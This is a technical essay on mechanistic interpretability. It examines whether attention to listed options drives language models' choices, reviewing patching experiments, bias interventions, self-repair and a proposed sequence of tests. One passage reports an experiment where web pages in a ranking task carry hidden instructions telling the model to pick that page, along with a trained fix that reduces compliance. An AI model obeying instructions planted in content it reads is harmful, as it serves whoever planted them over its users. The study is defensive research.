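Adiga and colleagues tested four models on more than 11,000 prompts. Their bias score is the average of $e^{1-b}$, where $b$ is the probability of the likelier person divided by that of the other. The score is 1 when the model has no preference and 0.37 when one person is twice as likely. They report a mean gain of 0.28, but the average gains they give for each model (0.313 for GPT-J, 0.190 for GPT-2 XL, 0.173 for Llama 2 and 0.127 for Llama 3) have a mean of 0.20. On GPT-J, perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text, rose by only 0.82%.

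To check whether the choice of layers mattered, they also applied the procedure in GPT-J to three random layers, to three from the middle of the ranking, and to three from the bottom. Applying it to the top three layers, or even to the top one alone, reduced $b$ more than any of these did.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ranking depends on the amount of attention. Halving a weight of 0.10 removes 0.05, while halving a weight of 0.002 removes only 0.001. The top layers may have had more effect because halving removed more attention from them. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount from every layer.

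The result is also limited because Adiga and colleagues chose the factor $\lambda$ separately for each prompt, using the outcome they wanted to improve. The search starts from a factor of 1, which changes nothing, so the final ratio can hardly be worse than the original. Any part of the model that affects the two probabilities would yield some gain. Random layers had the benefit of the same search, so the comparison between layers is more informative than the size of the gain.

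ATLAS therefore shows that scaling attention can change the choice, but not that unequal attention produced the original preference. Reducing attention to the grandfather would probably make him a less likely answer even if both people had initially received equal attention. Choosing one scaling factor on some prompts and applying it unchanged to others would give a better estimate of the effect. Scaling down attention to the less likely person would be a useful control.

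Adiga and colleagues first tried ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two people, which is closest to what an option attention score measures. They dropped it because ranking by attention to the likelier person reduced the bias more. So at least in this study, the difference in attention was a worse guide to where an intervention works.

### Patching the pattern or the whole output

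Patching avoids invented weights, because it uses weights that the model really produced on another prompt. Let $w_j = x_j W_V W_O$ be what a head would copy from position $j$ at full weight, and mark the values from the other prompt with a star. Output patching changes what the head writes by

$$\sum_j a^*_j w^*_j - \sum_j a_j w_j = \underbrace{\sum_j (a^*_j - a_j)\, w_j}_{\text{where the head reads}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a^*_j\,(w^*_j - w_j)}_{\text{what it finds there}}.$$

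Pattern patching makes only the change under the left brace.

Suppose a head puts 0.2 of its attention on A and 0.6 on B in the current prompt. At full weight, attention to A would change the logit difference by +4, and attention to B would change it by −4. In the other prompt, the head puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, and the full-weight effects are +5 and −4. The head's total effect is −1.6 in the current prompt and 2.2 in the other, so output patching adds 3.8. Pattern patching changes only the attention weights and adds 3.2. The remaining 0.6 comes from the stronger content at A in the other prompt.

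Sun and colleagues made this comparison on pairs of prompts with the same question and options but to which the model gave different answers. To create the pairs, they added a short argument for a wrong option to one prompt and a neutral sentence to the other. They kept the pairs in which the model switched from the correct option to the one the argument supported, and in which its chosen option led by at least 10 percentage points in both runs. For Llama 3 8B, this left 277 pairs on 64 questions.

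They patched each head's output, one at a time, from the neutral run into the run with the argument. In each model, one or two heads in the middle layers stood out, and they call these *decision heads*. They then patched only these heads' attention patterns. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the correct option, in percentage points.

| Model | Decision head | Whole output | Pattern only | Best head outside the group, whole output |
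|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 12.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 12.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 11.42 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 21.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 21.86 |

The attention pattern alone accounts for 70% to 89% of the effect of the heads' whole output. These heads mostly copy whichever option they attend to, usually from the line break after it. In Llama 3, Sun and colleagues passed the average vector for each option through the head's value and output matrices. The result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's output when the model chose that option.

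An increase in the head's total attention to the list of options could also explain the pattern result. The arguments and the neutral sentence differ in length, so Sun and colleagues copied only the weights on the list, which could have raised this total as well as changing its division among the options. In a later test, where the arguments described the wrong answer without naming it, they rescaled the copied weights to keep the total fixed. Copying the pattern still raised the correct option's probability by 51.16 points in Llama 3, compared with 55.42 for copying the whole output, so the division among the options accounts for most of the effect.

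Another experiment moved attention without a second prompt. At the line break after a target option, the edit strengthened the part of the key that draws the decision head's attention, and it removed that part from all other keys. Each of the four options was the target in turn, so an edit with no effect would score exactly 25%. At a strength of eight standard deviations, Llama 3 chose the target 56% of the time and Qwen3 90%. A similar edit to the values left the figure at 25%. Eight standard deviations is far outside the normal range, so the result shows that attention in these heads can determine the answer, but not how often it does.

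Decision heads also influence answers outside persuasion. Sun and colleagues tested them on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes that is the source of many of the ATLAS prompts. Each question has an ambiguous version, which lacks the facts needed to answer it, and an informative version, which supplies them. On 500 pairs per model, they patched each head's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one. The decision heads of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 again had the largest effect of any head, and patching them switched the answer to the one the facts supported in 44.6% and 47.4% of cases, respectively. In OLMo 2, the decision head had the second-largest effect, after a neighbouring head in the same layer.

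All of these questions have a correct answer, though for some it is "cannot be determined". The persuasion experiments also exclude near ties, which are likely to be common among preferences. The same heads might select the preferred option on "would you rather" questions, but that still has to be tested.

### Controls with random heads and layers

A head's effect is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the patching test, Sun and colleagues compared each decision head with all the others, which is better than sampling a few random heads. They used random heads in two other tests. The outputs of sixteen heads from different depths of each model separated the options much less clearly than the decision heads' outputs did.

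In the other test, Sun and colleagues had models pick the best of four web pages for a search query, where one page's text contained a hidden instruction to choose that page. They then trained a small correction to the keys of the decision heads so that the model would ignore the instruction. Llama 3 chose the page with the instruction 36.6% of the time after this correction, compared with 84.3% when they trained the same kind of correction on a random head in the same layer. The correction to the decision heads also changed about a quarter of Llama 3's choices when there was no hidden instruction.

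A random head can be a poor control if patching it barely changes its output. *When Every Choice Is Correct* reports that patching a control head changed a logit difference by less than 0.0001, but patching moved that head's output only 4.4% as far as it moved the output of the head under study. A change that small would probably have had little effect in any head.

The random heads used to test an option attention score should come from the same layers as the score's heads and give the options a similar amount of attention. The experimenter should move the same amount of attention weight in each head, and if the score uses four heads, compare them with random sets of four. If the experimenter chose the score's heads using other questions, the probability that they would have a larger effect than all of 100 random sets by luck is about 1%.

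Randomly chosen layers used for comparison also need to be at a similar depth and have the same amount of attention weight removed. Blocking attention in an early layer can change everything that follows, while blocking it in the last layer can affect only the final output. Without matching, this difference could be mistaken for evidence about the choice.

### Preferences without a correct answer

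*When Every Choice Is Correct* (November 2026) had models name a number between 1 and 30. On one prompt, Qwen3 4B answered 17. When the researchers raised the activity of a single unit in a feed-forward layer at the last position before the answer, the model answered 15 instead.

Both answers begin with 1, and the researchers removed the edit before the model processed that digit. After that, the edit could affect the output only through the keys and values stored at the edited position. After the 1, the logit for "7" minus the logit for "5" was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it.

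The researchers then swapped the stored keys or values in layers 32 and 33 between the two runs. Swapping the values produced about 54% of the shift, swapping the keys about 14%, and swapping both about 68%. The information attention copied seems to have mattered more here than where attention went, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found for decision heads.

A changed value in layer 32 also changes the queries and keys of later layers, so the exchanges don't cleanly separate routing from content, as the researchers acknowledge. The prompt was also unusual, because they selected it for the fact that the edit changed its answer. Its original lead for 17 over 15 was only 0.39, compared with a median gap of 19.8 between the two numbers across eighteen prompts. On another wording, where "7" led "5" by 10.9, a slightly stronger edit reduced the lead by 0.36 and the answer stayed 17. The selected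 prompt also listed no options, so an option attention score had nothing to measure. The result is a reason to test values as well as attention patterns, but it doesn't show how preferences usually work.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) gave a version of Qwen3 4B listed options, such as 20,000 dollars in six months or 500,000 dollars in ten years. On 71 pairs of prompts, the researchers patched each attention layer and each feed-forward layer, replacing its output with that from the opposing prompt. Patching attention layer 24 had the largest effect, producing about 56% of the full change in the answer. No other attention or feed-forward layer exceeded 50%.

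This locates a layer that the choice passes through, but it doesn't test an option attention score. The researchers patched the attention weights and values of all the layer's heads together, so the effect could come from either.

In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts also gave a time horizon and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for that horizon, so the choice involved more than a preference. Only 10 pairs had no horizon in either prompt. In a separate test with horizons of one to five years, about half the time the model chose an option that would pay out too late, and its choice depended on the order of the options.

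The four versions of the poem-and-program prompt provide better pairs for patching a preference. Suppose the model always chooses the poem, one head carries this choice by attending to the poem's line, and the experimenter patches this head in the version "A. poem, B. program". The table shows the expected answers.

| Version that supplies the patch | After pattern patching | After output patching |
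|---|---|---|
| A. program, B. poem | B | B |
| B. poem, A. program | A | B if the head copies the letter, A if it copies the place in the list |

In the first row, pattern patching makes the model choose the program, which it otherwise always rejects. That would be strong evidence that the head's attention selects the option. In the second row, the head attends to the same line in both versions, so patching only the pattern should have no effect. Any effect of output patching must then come from what the head copies.

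### Why blocking a head may change nothing

Models can often compensate for a blocked head, which researchers call *self-repair*. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on self-repair, also called the "Hydra effect", and warn that it can hide a component's importance.

The model can compensate for a blocked head in several ways. A later head may read the same option and write more when the earlier head writes nothing. A copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of tokens the model already predicts, will lower them less when those predictions are weaker. The final rescaling can also offset part of the loss. Suppose the contributions to the logit difference add up to 3, and one head supplies 1 of that. The model divides the sum by a factor that depends on the length of the final vector, and this factor is initially 1. If blocking the head also shortens the vector, so that the factor falls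 to 0.9, the logit difference becomes 2/0.9, or about 2.22. It falls by 0.78 instead of 1, although no other component has changed.

One can measure the compensation by comparing a head's direct logit contribution $C_h$ with the total effect of blocking it:

$$\text{repair} = C_h - \left(D - D_{-h}\right),$$

where $D$ is the logit difference in the normal run and $D_{-h}$ the one with the head blocked. If a head contributes 1.2 directly but blocking it lowers $D$ by only 0.3, later parts of the model have made up 0.9. Holding the outputs of later heads and feed-forward layers at their normal values prevents this, apart from the effect of the final rescaling.

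The number study used a similar method and found that later layers can also amplify an effect. The researchers patched head 26 of layer 33 and, separately, the other 31 heads of that layer. The immediate contributions to the logit difference were almost equal, at 0.022 and 0.023, but the final effects were 0.153 and 0.034. When the researchers held the outputs of the next two feed-forward layers fixed, the gap between the final effects fell from 0.119 to 0.002. Both patches changed the answer back to 17, so the answer alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

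A lack of change in the answer is therefore weak evidence that attention to an option had no role. It is just what one would expect if two heads both carried the choice and either was enough. Which direction of patching reveals a head depends on how the heads work together:

| Arrangement of two heads | Corrupt one in a normal run | Restore one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Little change | Choice returns |
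| Both are needed | Choice lost | Little change |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the disruption score at attention layer 24 was 0.39 higher than the recovery score. They attribute this to redundancy, but if other layers could replace layer 24, corrupting it should have had little effect. It seems more likely that several layers are needed.

Patching heads in groups is useful because their joint effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In a repeat of the experiment, patching the two decision heads of Qwen3 4B separately raised the correct option's probability by 36.0 and 28.0 percentage points, while patching them together raised it by 79.7. On the task with web pages, patching them separately raised it by 13.9 and 10.3 points, and patching them together raised it by 47.6.

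Two heads can have a large effect only when changed together, even if neither compensates for the other, because probabilities hardly change until two options have nearly equal logits. On BBQ, one of these heads changed the answer in only 6% of cases but moved the logit difference between the supported answer and "cannot be determined" from −22.8 to −11.5. Experimenters should report the change in logits, because a count of changed answers would have made this head look unimportant.

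### An order of tests

Before running the tests, the experimenter should use the selection set to fix the heads, the option tokens and the amount of weight to move. The tests then use new questions for which the model chooses the same content in all four versions.

1. **Patch the whole output** of the chosen heads between versions with the contents swapped. If the choice moves towards the other label, these heads can carry it. If it doesn't, the experimenter should patch larger groups and check the logits before ruling them out.

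2. **Patch only the pattern.** If most of the effect remains, where these heads attend affects the choice. If little remains, the choice depends mainly on what the heads copy, and the option attention score is measuring the wrong thing even if it predicts the answer.

3. **Move weight between the two options** in several steps and in both directions, with their total fixed. A choice that follows the weight, by the same rule on every question, supports the claim that more attention to an option makes the model more likely to choose it. If the logits move but the answer doesn't, attention has an influence that is too small to decide that question.

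4. **Repeat the same change in random heads** from the same layers. If they have a similar effect, the result says nothing special about the heads in the score. Attention in general may still matter.

5. **Freeze the pattern and change the prompt.** Sun and colleagues did this by changing what earlier layers wrote at the options while holding the decision heads' weights at their old values. Much of the change in the answer disappeared. When they instead copied only the new weights into an untouched run, much of the change returned. For a preference, the experimenter can swap the poem and the program and keep the old weights. If the model now answers with the old letter, its choice depends on these heads moving their attention. If it still follows the poem to the new letter, another route is enough to produce the choice.

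6. **Block attention to both options**, first in the chosen heads and then in all heads at the final prompt token. If the preference survives even the wider block, the final position doesn't need to read the options directly. The information may have arrived through another token, so the next step is to block the options from that token too.

Passing the second, third and fourth tests would justify saying that the attention of these heads affects the choice on questions of this kind. Only the freezing test can show that the model depends on that attention. Failing one test doesn't cancel the result of passing another. If the choice changes when the experimenter moves the attention, then the attention is a cause, even if the model can reach the same choice without it.
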